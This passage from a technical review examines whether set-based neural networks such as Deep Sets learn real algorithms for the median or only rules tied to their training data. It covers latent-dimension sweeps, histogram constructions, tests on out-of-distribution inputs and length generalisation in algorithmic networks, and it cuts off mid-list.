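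*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives the most direct support for the third view. It studies kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, on the same regression problem. The paper writes the memorizing solution as a sum of polynomial terms and shows that training picks up the simple terms first. Training starts with the average training task, then adds a term of degree three, which multiplies each yᵢ by xᵢ and by the new x. At this point the result is close to ridge regression. Later terms of higher degree pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. The general rule is therefore approximately the memorizing solution before training has added its higher-degree terms.

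The later terms depend on how the pool of tasks deviates from a Gaussian distribution, and this matters more than the number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon trained a simple network on only four tasks of three numbers each, chosen to have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. The network predicted new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion samples. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on pools of 256 tasks each. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformer whose pool matched the Gaussian's kurtosis kept generalizing throughout training, while those trained on ordinary pools of the same size memorized. The theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, but the transformer experiment suggests that it applies beyond kernel methods.

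Varied training can also extend the range beyond the training data. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that when tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces, a model can generalize to regions that have zero probability in training.

### Networks trained as general estimators

The same idea underlies attempts to train networks as statistical procedures for whole families of distributions. In a small demonstration, *Learning to be a Statistician* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) trained networks with one hidden layer to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian from 100 samples. The training data came from 100,000 Gaussians with different means and standard deviations.

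The networks were compared with maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a Gaussian, this gives the sample's own mean and standard deviation (with the sum of squared deviations divided by 100 rather than 99). The test Gaussians had means drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 and standard deviations between 0 and 100, whereas the training parameters followed a bell-shaped distribution. The networks' accuracy was very similar to that of maximum likelihood, and on some test sets both made the same errors. Nobody had given the networks these formulas or used them as training targets. However, every test set came from a Gaussian, so the result covers a wide range of means and standard deviations but only one shape of distribution.

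Wu and colleagues then applied the approach to a harder problem, estimating from a small sample how many different values a database column contains. Their estimator, trained only on artificial data, outperformed existing ones on nine real datasets. *Meta-Statistical Learning* (2025) similarly reports that networks that take sets as input can learn to estimate standard deviations and test for normality across diverse distributions.

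*Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) provides guarantees for such networks. Its network encodes each element separately and averages the encodings, as a version of Deep Sets would, to get an initial estimate. It then refines the estimate several times, using information from the whole dataset each time, which gives it some of the flexibility of Equilibrium Aggregation. For training, a program draws parameters from a chosen distribution and generates a dataset from them, and the loss is the squared error of the network's estimate.

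The ideal result of this training is the posterior mean, which depends on the chosen distribution of parameters. Li and Yang prove that this dependence becomes negligible for large datasets. Under suitable conditions, the trained network's estimate θ̂ and the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂_ML satisfy

√M × |θ̂ − θ̂_ML| → 0 as the dataset size M grows.

The difference between the estimates becomes small even compared with their sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√M. The required network size and number of training datasets grow at most polynomially with M. For smoother problems, the number of datasets grows almost in proportion to M.

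The guarantee assumes that the data come from the family of distributions used in training and that training succeeds well enough. For trained networks, it also applies to new datasets drawn in the same way as the training datasets. Relying on the training distribution can help when samples are small. Li and Yang's network estimated the parameters of a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with lower error than maximum likelihood.

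### What this predicts for the median

If these results carry over, a network trained on a wider family of distributions should come closer to the true median of unusual sets. For an estimate based on the mean alone, we can calculate the effect. Suppose each training set consists of M numbers drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1, and the centre of the interval varies from set to set around 0.5, following a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ. Moving the centre shifts the mean and the median equally, so it adds τ² both to the variance of the mean and to its covariance with the median. The best estimate is then 0.5 + b × (mean − 0.5), with

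b = (τ² + 1/(8M)) / (τ² + 1/(12M)).

For τ = 0 this is the factor of 1.5 for a single uniform distribution. As τ grows, b approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the mean. The table shows the effect for M = 500. The last column gives the error on a set with a mean and median of 0.1, which is typical of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2.

| Spread of centres in training (τ) | Factor b | RMSE on uniform sets between 0 and 1 | Error on the unusual set |
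|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.0112 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.0114 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.0129 | 0.003 |

The error on the unusual set falls by a factor of about 60, while the error on the original kind of set rises by only 15%. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found a similar trade-off for kernel methods, where more varied tasks improved accuracy on new tasks but reduced it on the training tasks. For networks that learn their own features, more varied tasks mainly improved accuracy on new tasks.

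Varying the centres doesn't help with every unusual set. If 200 numbers are near 0 and 300 are near 1, the mean is about 0.6 and the median is near 1, so even b = 1 leaves an error of about 0.4. The training family would have to include lopsided sets as well. The mean would then predict the median poorly, and training would favour an encoder that preserves more information. For example, counting how many numbers fall below each of 99 evenly spaced thresholds locates the median of any set between 0 and 1 to within an interval of 0.01, and choosing the middle of that interval gives an error of at most about 0.005. As in Turnbull and Simon's experiments, the kind of variety would matter more than the number of distributions.

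The median experiments by Wagstaff and colleagues and by Bartunov and colleagues don't test this prediction, because both used the same three types of distribution throughout.

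## What a limited latent dimension can and cannot show

In the 2019 dimension sweep, networks came close to their lowest error with the latent dimension N well below the set size M. Wagstaff and colleagues explained this by saying that the networks had not learned an algorithm. This follows if an algorithm has to be exact, because computing the median exactly requires N to be at least M. But the argument adds little for these networks, because their ReLU encoders already rule out exactness at every N.

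The inference fails if an algorithm only has to come within a stated error of the median on every set. At least one procedure does this with a number of latent coordinates that depends on the permitted error but not on M.

### A histogram that works for every set

In the following derivation, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. We divide this range into K intervals of length 1/K and assign one latent coordinate to each, so N = K. The k-th coordinate of φ(x) is a ramp that equals 1 when x is below the k-th interval, falls linearly from 1 to 0 across the interval, and equals 0 above it.

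Let c_k be the sum of this coordinate over the set. It roughly counts the elements below the interval's upper end. It is at least the number of elements at or below the lower end and at most the number below the upper end.

Let r be the median's position in sorted order, which is (M + 1)/2 for odd M. The decoder computes

ρ(c) = (1/K) × Σ g(c_k),

where g(c) is 1 if c is at most r − 1, 0 if c is at least r, and a straight line in between. Each interval then falls under one of three cases:

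- If the interval lies entirely below the median, at most r − 1 elements are below its upper end. So c_k is at most r − 1, and the interval adds 1/K to the output.
- If it lies entirely above the median, at least r elements are at or below its lower end. So c_k is at least r, and the interval adds nothing.
- If it contains the median, it adds something between 0 and 1/K.

The output therefore lies in the same interval as the median, and the error is at most 1/K. The proof does not depend on where the numbers came from or how many there are. It also covers even M if the median is the lower of the two middle numbers, with r = M/2. If set sizes vary, one extra coordinate that is always 1 gives the decoder the number of elements.

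For the set {0.08, 0.31, 0.46, 0.52, 0.77} and K = 5, r = 3 and the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The element 0.31 lies a little past the middle of the second interval, so it adds 0.45 to the second coordinate. The sum over all five elements is (0.6, 1.45, 3.1, 4.15, 5). The first two values are below 2 and the others are above 3, so the output is 2/5 = 0.4. The median is 0.46, and the error of 0.06 is within the guaranteed 0.2.

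The guarantee also covers very different sets. For {0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99}, the sum is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.25), and the output is 1 instead of the median, 0.95. For {0, 0, 1, 1, 1}, every coordinate of the sum is 2, and the output is 1, the exact median.

### What the bottleneck allowed in 2019

Wagstaff and colleagues tested one trained network, with M = 500 and N = 100, on hand-made sets of numbers between 0 and 1. On one set, its estimate of the median was off by 0.41. A histogram with 100 coordinates would have been within 0.01 of the median on each of these sets, so the bottleneck did not make the large errors unavoidable.

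The rest of the network didn't force them either. Each ramp is the difference of two ReLU units, and so is each g. With N = 100, the encoder needs about 100 units in its first layer and the decoder needs 200, while the actual layers had 1,000. The weights don't have to be extreme, since the steepest ramp has a slope of 100. This gives the construction a big practical advantage over the exact method based on power sums, which fails in ordinary computer arithmetic.

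The histogram's error grows with the range it has to cover. To cover numbers from −3 to 3, 100 evenly spaced thresholds would be 0.06 apart, and keeping the error to at most 0.01 would take 600. Some of the training sets came from Gaussian and Gamma distributions, which have no upper limit. If a set lies entirely beyond the last threshold, the histogram estimates its median as that threshold, however far away the true median is.

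A network can also use the same 100 coordinates to build an estimate that depends on the distribution. Suppose it places all its thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, spaced 0.002 apart. Sets of 500 uniform numbers almost always have medians in that range, and for those medians the error is at most 0.002 instead of 0.01. For 500 numbers between 0.8 and 1, every coordinate is 0, and the output is 0.6. Training on uniform sets favors the narrow arrangement because it lowers the average error. So Wagstaff and colleagues may well be right that their networks relied on the training distribution, but a small N is not evidence of this.

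### Medians with limited memory

Computer scientists distinguished exact from approximate medians long before Deep Sets. In *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage*, Munro and Paterson (1980) studied programs that read numbers from a tape and can keep only some of them in memory. Such a program can compare two numbers only while both are in memory. To find the exact median in one pass, it needs room for just over half of the numbers, or 252 for a set of 501.

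The reason resembles the proof that an exact Deep Sets network needs M coordinates. After reading 251 of the 501 numbers, the program can't discard any of those 251, because any of them could still be the median. For example, the smallest becomes the median if all 250 remaining numbers are smaller, and the largest does if they are all larger.

More readings reduce the memory needed. With two readings it has to grow only about as fast as √M, apart from a logarithmic factor, and with P readings roughly as fast as M^(1/P). Here too, an assumption about the inputs allows a smaller summary. If the numbers arrive in random order and a small chance of failure is acceptable, one reading with memory of order √M is enough. The program keeps a block of neighbouring values near the current median and counts how many numbers it has discarded above and below the block. The difference between these counts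 drifts like a random walk, which typically gets about √M away from zero in M steps, so a block a few times that long will nearly always still contain the median at the end. If the tape is in ascending order, however, the program keeps discarding numbers above its block and loses the median.

Approximate answers take much less memory. In *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries*, Gan, Ding and colleagues (2018) designed a summary for databases that have to report medians and other quantiles quickly. It stores the count, the smallest and largest values, and the averages of the first k powers of the values and of their logarithms. This fits into 200 bytes, enough for 25 numbers of 64 bits each. On test datasets of 20,000 to 100 million values, the average error was at most 1%.

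Apart from the smallest and largest values, this summary has the form of a Deep Sets encoder. Two summaries can be merged by adding their sums, and each uses only the first few powers from the exact construction. Gan and colleagues' formula for rounding errors implies that, for numbers between 0 and 1, only about the first 12 powers are useful in 64-bit arithmetic, while the exact construction for 500 numbers needs the first 500.

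Many datasets share the same 12 power sums, so the program picks the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds the least information beyond the stored values, and computes the median from that. Given only that the numbers lie between 0 and 1, it would choose the uniform distribution and return 0.5. A trained network's decoder resolves the same ambiguity with the average over its training distribution. Gan and colleagues instead use maximum entropy as a fixed assumption. It suits smooth data, but they found that it works less well when the values form discrete clusters.

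They also derive a bound that holds for all data in a fixed range. If two datasets agree on their first k power sums, their quantile errors, averaged over that range, differ by at most a multiple of 1/k. Gan and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful in practice. Because it limits an average, it also does little to constrain the median in particular.

The 1% in their results is an error in rank, whereas the histogram and the RMSE of the median experiments concern values. An answer can have a small error in one and a large error in the other. In a set of 250 zeros and 251 ones, the median is 1, so an answer of 0 is off by one position in sorted order but by 1 in value. If 501 numbers all lie between 0.502 and 0.508, an answer of 0.5 is off by less than 0.01 in value but lies below every element.

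*It Just Takes Two* (2026) presents a similar view of Deep Sets networks that average their encodings to infer the parameters of a dataset's source. For some sources, the relevant information is in an order statistic, such as the maximum when numbers are uniform between 0 and an unknown limit. No fixed number of averages captures this information completely, but according to the paper, wider encodings should approximate it better. In a test where the correct answer could be calculated, the paper's method stayed close to that answer for sets of up to 100,000 elements.

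### What the critical point measures

Under the 10% rule, a critical point marks where extra coordinates stop helping much, and this depends on how well the networks were trained.

Suppose imperfect training leaves an RMSE of e that extra coordinates cannot remove, and the bottleneck adds an independent error of b. The total is √(e² + b²), which is within 10% of e once b is below about 0.46e. For a histogram whose estimate is the midpoint between two thresholds, b is about 0.29/N. If e is 0.01, the critical point is about 63. If better training lowers e to 0.002, the critical point rises to about 315 for the same task and architecture.

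The same effect can make critical points rise with M. Medians of larger random sets vary less, so the lowest error probably falls as sets grow, and the 10% rule then requires more accuracy. For uniform numbers, the spread of the medians is 0.5/√M. With a fixed accuracy, the N that a histogram with evenly spaced thresholds needs would not depend on M. But if e stayed at a fixed fraction of the spread, N would double whenever M quadrupled. The critical points that Wagstaff and colleagues found rose faster than √M, roughly in proportion to M, so this calculation doesn't fully explain them. It does show that critical points can rise with M for reasons other than the theorem that exact medians take M coordinates.

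Training was also short. The learning rate fell by a factor of about 150 over the 500 batches, so the rates for all the steps add up to only about 99 times the initial rate, and the last 200 batches contribute 4% of that total. The networks used Adam, a training method that usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by only about 0.1 in the whole run. Wagstaff and colleagues say that training had converged by the end, but a shrinking learning rate flattens the error curve whether or not a better solution exists.

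Longer training could raise or lower the critical points. If it reduced the error of wide networks most, the critical points would rise, as in the calculation above. But a wide network starts with more random coordinates, some of which will happen to be useful, while a narrow network has to learn its few coordinates during training. If narrow networks mainly needed more training, longer runs would bring their error closer to that of wide networks, and the critical points would fall. The paper does not report any longer runs that could settle this.

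Averaging over 500 random seeds can hide a rare success. Suppose every run has an error of 0.020, except that at N = 1,000 one run in ten learns a better procedure and has an error of 0.002. The average error at N = 1,000 is then 0.0182. Since 0.020 is less than 10% above that, the rule would place the critical point at a much smaller N, just as it would if no run had learned the better procedure.

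### A sweep with medians of vectors

For medians of vectors, *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* reports that the critical N grew as a power of the set size and of the vector length, but gives the values only in a graph and does not state the exponents. Some earlier analyses surveyed by Xie and Tong had suggested exponential growth.

The result is compatible with a wide range of explanations. By the paper's theorem, the required latent dimension N is between M(D + 1) and M⁵D² for M vectors with D coordinates and an encoder based on powers. For ten vectors with two coordinates, these bounds are 30 and 400,000.

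The target also falls outside the theorem, which covers only continuous functions. In the set {(0.2, 0.5), (0.50, 0.1), (0.51, 0.9)}, the middle vector is (0.50, 0.1). Raising 0.50 to 0.52 makes (0.51, 0.9) the middle vector, so the second coordinate of the answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. A network with continuous φ and ρ can't reproduce this jump for any N, so it must have an error of about 0.4 on some nearby set.

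Finally, the encoder in this experiment was a single layer, so N determined both the size of the latent sum and the number of units available for computing it. A ramp requires two ReLU units, and probably about as many of the smooth units used here. A network with a small N may therefore have failed because its encoder was too simple, even if the sum could hold enough information. The 2019 design avoided this problem by giving the encoder two layers of 1,000 units before the bottleneck.

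### A counting sweep with predicted thresholds

A sweep is more informative if theory predicts where performance should change. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) works out such predictions for a counting task. The network reads a sequence of symbols and reports, for each position, how often the symbol there occurs in the whole sequence. For A, B, D, D, B, B the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used 32 different symbols and sequences of length 10.

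The networks were one-layer transformers. They represent each symbol by an embedding, which is a list of d numbers, and compute a weighted sum of the embeddings in the sequence. The dimension d therefore limits the information in the sum, much as N does in Deep Sets. A layer with p hidden units then turns the result into a count.

If d is at least 32, the embeddings can all be at right angles to one another, and the network can read each symbol's count off the sum without interference. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings overlap, so other symbols distort the count. But counts are whole numbers, so the network can still be exactly right if the distortion is small enough to round away. With the median, by contrast, any distortion shows up in the answer.

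Behrens and colleagues describe two ways of counting. In relation-based counting, self-attention compares the symbol at each position with all the others, and a single hidden unit is enough to extract the result. In inventory-based counting, the hidden layer has one unit for every symbol in the alphabet. They wrote down weights for both methods and calculated how much overlap between vectors each could tolerate. They then used the Welch bound, which limits how close to perpendicular 32 vectors can be in d dimensions, to find the smallest possible d for these constructions.

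| How the network adds the embeddings | Hidden units | Predicted smallest d |
|---|---|---|
| fixed weights | 32 | 29 |
| attention without softmax | 1 | 30 |
| attention without softmax | 32 | 7 |
| attention with softmax | 32 | 7 |

Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and it can suppress the contributions of symbols that overlap only partly. With softmax, the smallest successful networks were close to the predicted size. (The formulas for the last two rows, rounded up as printed, give 8.) The predictions for the first three rows assume ideal embeddings, which may not exist. For the third row, Behrens and colleagues constructed a solution that works with d = 12, which agrees with the trained networks' results.

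They tried 14 values each of d and p, trained five networks for every combination, and marked the combinations where at least one network answered everything correctly, so even a rare success counted. They trained each network on 5 million sequences, about 300 times as many examples as in the 2019 median sweep.

Even so, the thresholds did not always reflect what the architecture could represent. For attention with softmax and an extra symbol at the start of each sequence, Behrens and colleagues wrote a correct solution with only four dimensions, but training never produced one. They suspect that the solution requires too much numerical precision to be learned. Networks did worse on sequences of length 30, even at sizes where solutions exist, apparently because the amount of training was not increased. If this also happens with medians, training for a fixed number of batches could make larger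 sets appear to need a larger N.

Success above a threshold doesn't show which method a network uses either. When d and p are both at least 32, attention without softmax can count by either method. Behrens and colleagues examined the weights of such networks and could not tell whether the networks used one method or a mixture.

### Designing a more informative sweep

The median is an awkward target for a sweep because simple estimates already do so well. A useful comparison would be the alternating sum, which Wagstaff and colleagues proved takes M coordinates even to approximate. For 501 uniform numbers between 0 and 1, the alternating sum has the same distribution as the median, so always answering 0.5 gives an RMSE of 0.022 for either target. The distributions match because the sorted numbers divide the range into 502 interchangeable gaps, and each target is the sum of 251 of them: the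 lowest 251 for the median, and every other gap, starting with the first, for the alternating sum.

But counts that predict the median well hardly help with the alternating sum. With 100 thresholds, about five elements lie between each threshold and the next, and the counts contain little information about the individual gaps between elements. If networks with N above M had a much lower error on this target than networks with N = 100, that would be evidence of a nearly exact procedure. If the error stayed near 0.022 even at N = 1,000, that would suggest that training doesn't find such a procedure when the architecture has room for it.

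Networks whose encoder takes several elements at a time need their own comparison, and Sved and colleagues also derived limits for these. For sets of 500 numbers, their lower bound for approximating every continuous set function is 499 coordinates if the encoder takes single elements, but 12 if it takes pairs. The true minimum for pairs may be higher than 12, but N = 100 would not be surprising for such a network.

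A sweep could also test each network on sets of other sizes. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) trained networks on sets of 500 elements to estimate statistics such as entropy, then tested them on sets of up to 4,500. Designs that matched the task better performed better at both the original size and the larger ones. For the median, a network with N = 500 could in principle be exact on sets of 500 numbers but not on sets of 4,500. A histogram with a coordinate for the set size would keep the same guarantee at both sizes.

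The most useful change would be to replace the 10% rule with a fixed accuracy and repeat the sweep with longer training until the results stop changing. The table compares four solutions, each with an average error of at most 0.01 on large sets of uniformly distributed numbers.

| Solution | N for M = 500 | N for M = 5,000 | Largest error on any set between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one count of the elements above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 |
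| 100 thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 100 thresholds between 0 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| exact recovery from power sums | 500 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the N needed for a fixed accuracy grew in proportion to M, that would suggest a procedure that preserves the whole set. A constant N would suggest an approximation, but it would not show which of the two solutions with 100 thresholds the network had learned. These two solutions differ substantially only on sets with medians below 0.4 or above 0.6, which uniform sampling almost never produces.

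## What inputs outside the training distribution can show

Two rules can agree on ordinary training sets and still give very different answers on unusual ones. In 2019 Wagstaff and colleagues used three hand-made sets to test one of their trained networks, which had M = 500 and N = 100:

- For 500 ones, the network output 0.933. The median is 1.
- For 200 ones and 300 zeros, it output 0.413. The median is 0.
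- For the evenly spaced numbers 0.002, 0.004, ..., 1.0, it output 0.5006. They gave the correct answer as 0.5000.

The training distributions would almost never produce either of the first two sets, so Wagstaff and colleagues took the poor results on them as a sign that the network uses information about those distributions. The good result on the third set did not surprise them, because that set looks more like a sample from the uniform distribution.

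The third set is also very improbable. Exactly 50 of its 500 elements fall into each tenth of the range, which has a chance of about 2 in 100 billion for uniform random numbers. But its mean and its number of elements below 0.5 are ordinary, so an estimate that uses only these features still works. Whether a set is unusual enough to be a good test therefore depends on the rule being tested.

### Which rules fit the three outputs

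The table compares the outputs with several candidate rules, which Wagstaff and colleagues did not do. The counting rule is Bahadur's approximation for uniform numbers, which estimates the median as the fraction of elements above 0.5.

| Rule | 500 ones | 200 ones, 300 zeros | Evenly spaced numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained network (observed) | 0.933 | 0.413 | 0.5006 |
| exact median | 1 | 0 | 0.5000 |
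| average of the middle 50 elements | 1 | 0 | 0.5010 |
| mean | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5010 |
| counting rule | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5000 |
| 0.5 + 1.5 × (mean − 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.5015 |
| always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5000 |

The result on the second set is strong evidence that the network doesn't compute the exact median. It also rules out any close approximation that works on all sets, such as the histogram with 100 thresholds. But it can't distinguish the mean from the counting rule, because in a set of zeros and ones both equal the share of ones. The third set doesn't help distinguish any of the rules, since even a constant answer of 0.5 does well on it.

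No rule in the table gives 0.933 for the first set. A rule that pulls the mean slightly towards 0.5 fits better:

0.5 + 0.866 × (mean − 0.5).

The factor 0.866 comes from the first output. With that factor, the formula gives 0.413 for the second set, which matches the network's output, and 0.5009 for the third. The counting rule with the same factor fits equally well. The formula's match could be a coincidence, because the second set is its only real check.

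The network may also follow no simple rule on such sets. If a set's latent sum is far from those of all the training sets, the training error can't be used to predict the output, which depends on how the decoder happens to extrapolate.

The evidence comes from a single network. Which estimates work well also depends on the parameters of its Gaussian and Gamma training distributions. These parameters are not stated, so the table may be missing some candidates.

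### Sets that separate the rules

Other sets would distinguish the remaining candidates. The following answers are calculations, not outputs of a trained network.

| Rule | 300 × 0.45, 200 × 1.0 | 220 × 0.4, 280 × 1.0 | 255 × 0, 245 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact median | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| average of the middle 50 elements | 0.45 | 1 | 0.4 |
| mean | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| counting rule | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

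In the first of these sets, the mean and the counting rule differ by 0.27, but the median and the counting rule differ by only 0.05. That is less than the 2019 network's error of 0.067 on a set of 500 ones, so an output of 0.43 would be hard to interpret. In the second set, the median, the mean and the counting rule all differ from each other by at least 0.17. Pulling the mean or the count towards 0.5 by the factor above changes them by only about 0.03 and 0.01 respectively, so the three would still be distinguishable.

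The third set is almost evenly split between zeros and ones, and it tests whether a network averages the middle 50 elements. A network that does this would have passed all three of the 2019 tests, but it would be off by 0.4 on this set.

### Testing on larger sets

Another common test changes the number of elements. Zaheer and colleagues trained Deep Sets to sum lists of at most 10 digits and tested it on longer lists, counting an answer as correct only if it rounded to the exact sum. Deep Sets did much better than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. An encoder that passes on each digit's value would explain this, because it works for any number of digits.

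In a second version, the digits were images of handwriting, and accuracy fell as the sets grew. Zaheer and colleagues note that the best classifiers for these images misread about 1% of them. The chance of misreading at least one of 50 is therefore 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, which closely matches the error they observed. The network apparently still added correctly, but in a larger set it was more likely to misread a digit and so get the total wrong.

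In *Learning Aggregation Functions*, Pellegrini and colleagues (2020) found a different result for the median. They trained networks on sets of 2 to 10 whole numbers between 0 and 9 and tested them on sets of up to 50. They deliberately varied the correct answers in the test sets, because the maximum of a large random set would otherwise nearly always be 9. Their version of Deep Sets, which combined the encodings with three sums, three means and three maxima, learned the sum, mean and maximum well enough to handle larger sets but failed on the median.

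Their own network replaced these fixed operations with a formula whose exponents change during training, and its error on the median stayed stable as the sets grew. Another network had operations such as the variance built in, but it did badly on larger sets even when the task was to compute one of those operations.

Deep Sets may have failed on the median partly because its final layer was too simple. Pellegrini and colleagues describe their own network as having a single linear layer after the encodings are combined. If their Deep Sets network had the same final layer, it could add up the sums, means and maxima with different weights, but it could not check where a count passes half the elements. This can't be the whole explanation, because Deep Sets had the same problems when they repeated the experiment with images of digits and a deeper decoder.

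An exact solution was available in principle. If all elements are whole numbers from 0 to 9, ten sums can record how often each digit occurs, and these counts determine the median of a set of any size. The requirement that N be at least M applies to numbers that can vary continuously.

Networks can also adapt to the size of the sets they were trained on when the target is not a number. In *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations*, Soelch, Akhundov and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise objects from 1,000 points on their surfaces, then tested them with 100 and 50 points. The most accurate network lost about as much accuracy at each reduction as another network, which learned how to weight the points, lost over both. Soelch and colleagues called for more testing under conditions that differ from training.

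### Why the median is sensitive to set size

Repeating every element of {1, 2, 9} leaves the mean and the median unchanged but doubles the sum of the elements' encodings. A network that averages its encodings therefore gives the same output for both sets, while one that sums them may not. *On Transferring Transferability* proves that, under suitable conditions, an averaging network's output converges as the network receives larger samples from the same distribution. In a test with untrained networks, the outputs of an averaging network converged, while those of networks that took sums or maxima kept changing.

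The proof relies on continuity, which causes a problem for the median. A set of 251 zeros and 250 ones has median 0, and a set of 250 zeros and 251 ones has median 1, but their average encodings differ by only 1/501 of the difference between φ(0) and φ(1). As the sets grow, the two averages approach the same point, so a continuous decoder must give nearly the same output for both. An averaging network that doesn't also receive the number of elements must therefore be off by almost 0.5 on some large set.

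A test at a new set size can also be unfair. The 2019 network always received 500 numbers in training. If it received 1,000, its latent sum would be about twice as large as any in training, so even a decoder that is exact for sets of 500 could fail.

### Why training data cannot choose between rules

Suppose a rule sorts a set and averages its middle ninth, using fractions of elements where necessary. For nine elements, the middle ninth is the middle element. For a smaller odd number of elements, it is part of the middle element. For an even number up to 10, it is equal parts of the two middle elements. The rule therefore gives the exact median of every set of up to 10 numbers, and no training set in the experiment by Pellegrini and colleagues could show that it is wrong.

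However, the rule fails on a set of 25 zeros and 24 nines. The median is 0, but the rule gives 3.7 because the middle ninth contains about 3.2 zeros and 2.2 nines.

Training computes a network's weights from examples and some random numbers. If two rules agree on all the examples, training returns the same weights whichever one the experimenter had in mind. The network can't match both rules on an input set where they differ. Any tendency to follow one rule over the other has to come from the architecture, the encoding of the inputs or the training method.

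*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) proved that some networks have no such preference even when one rule seems obvious to people. In its example, the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good, and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appears in those words.

Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learning method L gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position of a word, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The theorem has two conditions:

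1. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Swapping the letters in both the training data and the test word does not change the rating.
2. τ(D) = D. The swap leaves the training data unchanged, which is true here because they contain neither letter.

It follows that

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

When both conditions hold, the network must give YZ and YY the same rating, so it has not learned that the letters must match.

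The first condition holds for standard networks if each letter has its own input, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise. Swapping Y and Z then only swaps two inputs, and neither the random starting weights nor gradient descent favours one input over another. (Because the starting weights are random, the two ratings have the same probability distribution and need not be equal in a single run.)

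Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested this with networks that had one to three hidden layers. They trained the networks on the words AA to XX and 48 words with two different letters, and repeated the experiment 40 times. When each letter had its own input, the ratings of new words containing Y and Z showed no sign of the rule. When each letter instead switched on three of 26 inputs, so that different letters could share inputs, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY. The words were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from the encoding.

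The theorem doesn't apply directly to the median networks, because they receive each number's value through the same input. What they learn about 0.5 can therefore affect how they treat 0.9. But they may still extend the wrong rule. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a similar result for graph networks, which have solutions that do well on small graphs and fail on large ones.

### Length generalisation

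Length generalisation means success on sequences longer than those in training. In an early large study, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, grouped by the kind of memory a program needs to solve them. Standard recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks that need more than a fixed amount of memory, even when they fitted the training data perfectly. Some networks with an added stack or memory tape succeeded.

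Results also depended on the input lengths used in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which language models with up to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. But after training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit ones.

Quickselect, a standard procedure for finding the element at a given position in sorted order, is closely related to finding the median. It is one of thirty textbook algorithms in the CLRS-30 benchmark, where networks train on at most 16 items and are tested on 64. *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Xu and Veličković, 2024) lists Quickselect scores of 0.5%, 6% and 19% for three earlier networks, all of which scored at least 95% on finding the minimum. Xu and Veličković raised the Quickselect score to 87% by replacing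 a symmetric way of combining information from the items with a recurrent network that reads it in order. A single network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) has since averaged 97.2% across all thirty tasks.

Mohsenvand also trained a network to find the largest of at most 16 items. In each of ten training runs, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every tested size up to 16,384 items. For each item, the network counts how many others outrank it, and the maximum is the item with a count of zero. The counts are whole numbers, and the network passes on only whether one count is larger than another or equal to it. The same operations could in principle identify the median of an odd number of different items, since the median has as many items above it as below it.

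Some other successes needed more help from the designers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained a network to sort lists of 16 numbers by inserting each number into its place among the earlier ones. It sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. After each step, the network rounds its internal record of the procedure to one of a few allowed states, so small errors do not build up. But the network also needed extra training signals about the progress of each insertion, and without them it failed even on lists of 16.

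*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) used similar discrete states to achieve perfect test scores on several algorithms and to guarantee correct results on any test data. Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe another approach, in which Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer to add short numbers. They then repeatedly retrained it on its own answers to slightly longer problems until it could add numbers of the desired length.

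### When a sound procedure fails

A network can fail on large or unusual inputs even though it has learned a suitable procedure. Mohsenvand found this in a second version of the network for finding the maximum, which used soft counts, where each comparison can contribute a fraction instead of 0 or 1. Its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand kept the trained weights but switched to whole-number counts, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size. The network had learned the right comparisons but added up their results too imprecisely.

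Suppose each item that should count as 0 contributes 0.001 instead. Fifteen such items add 0.015, which is harmless, but 4,095 of them add about 4, as much as four real rivals.

Mohsenvand distinguishes three ways in which standard attention fails as inputs grow:

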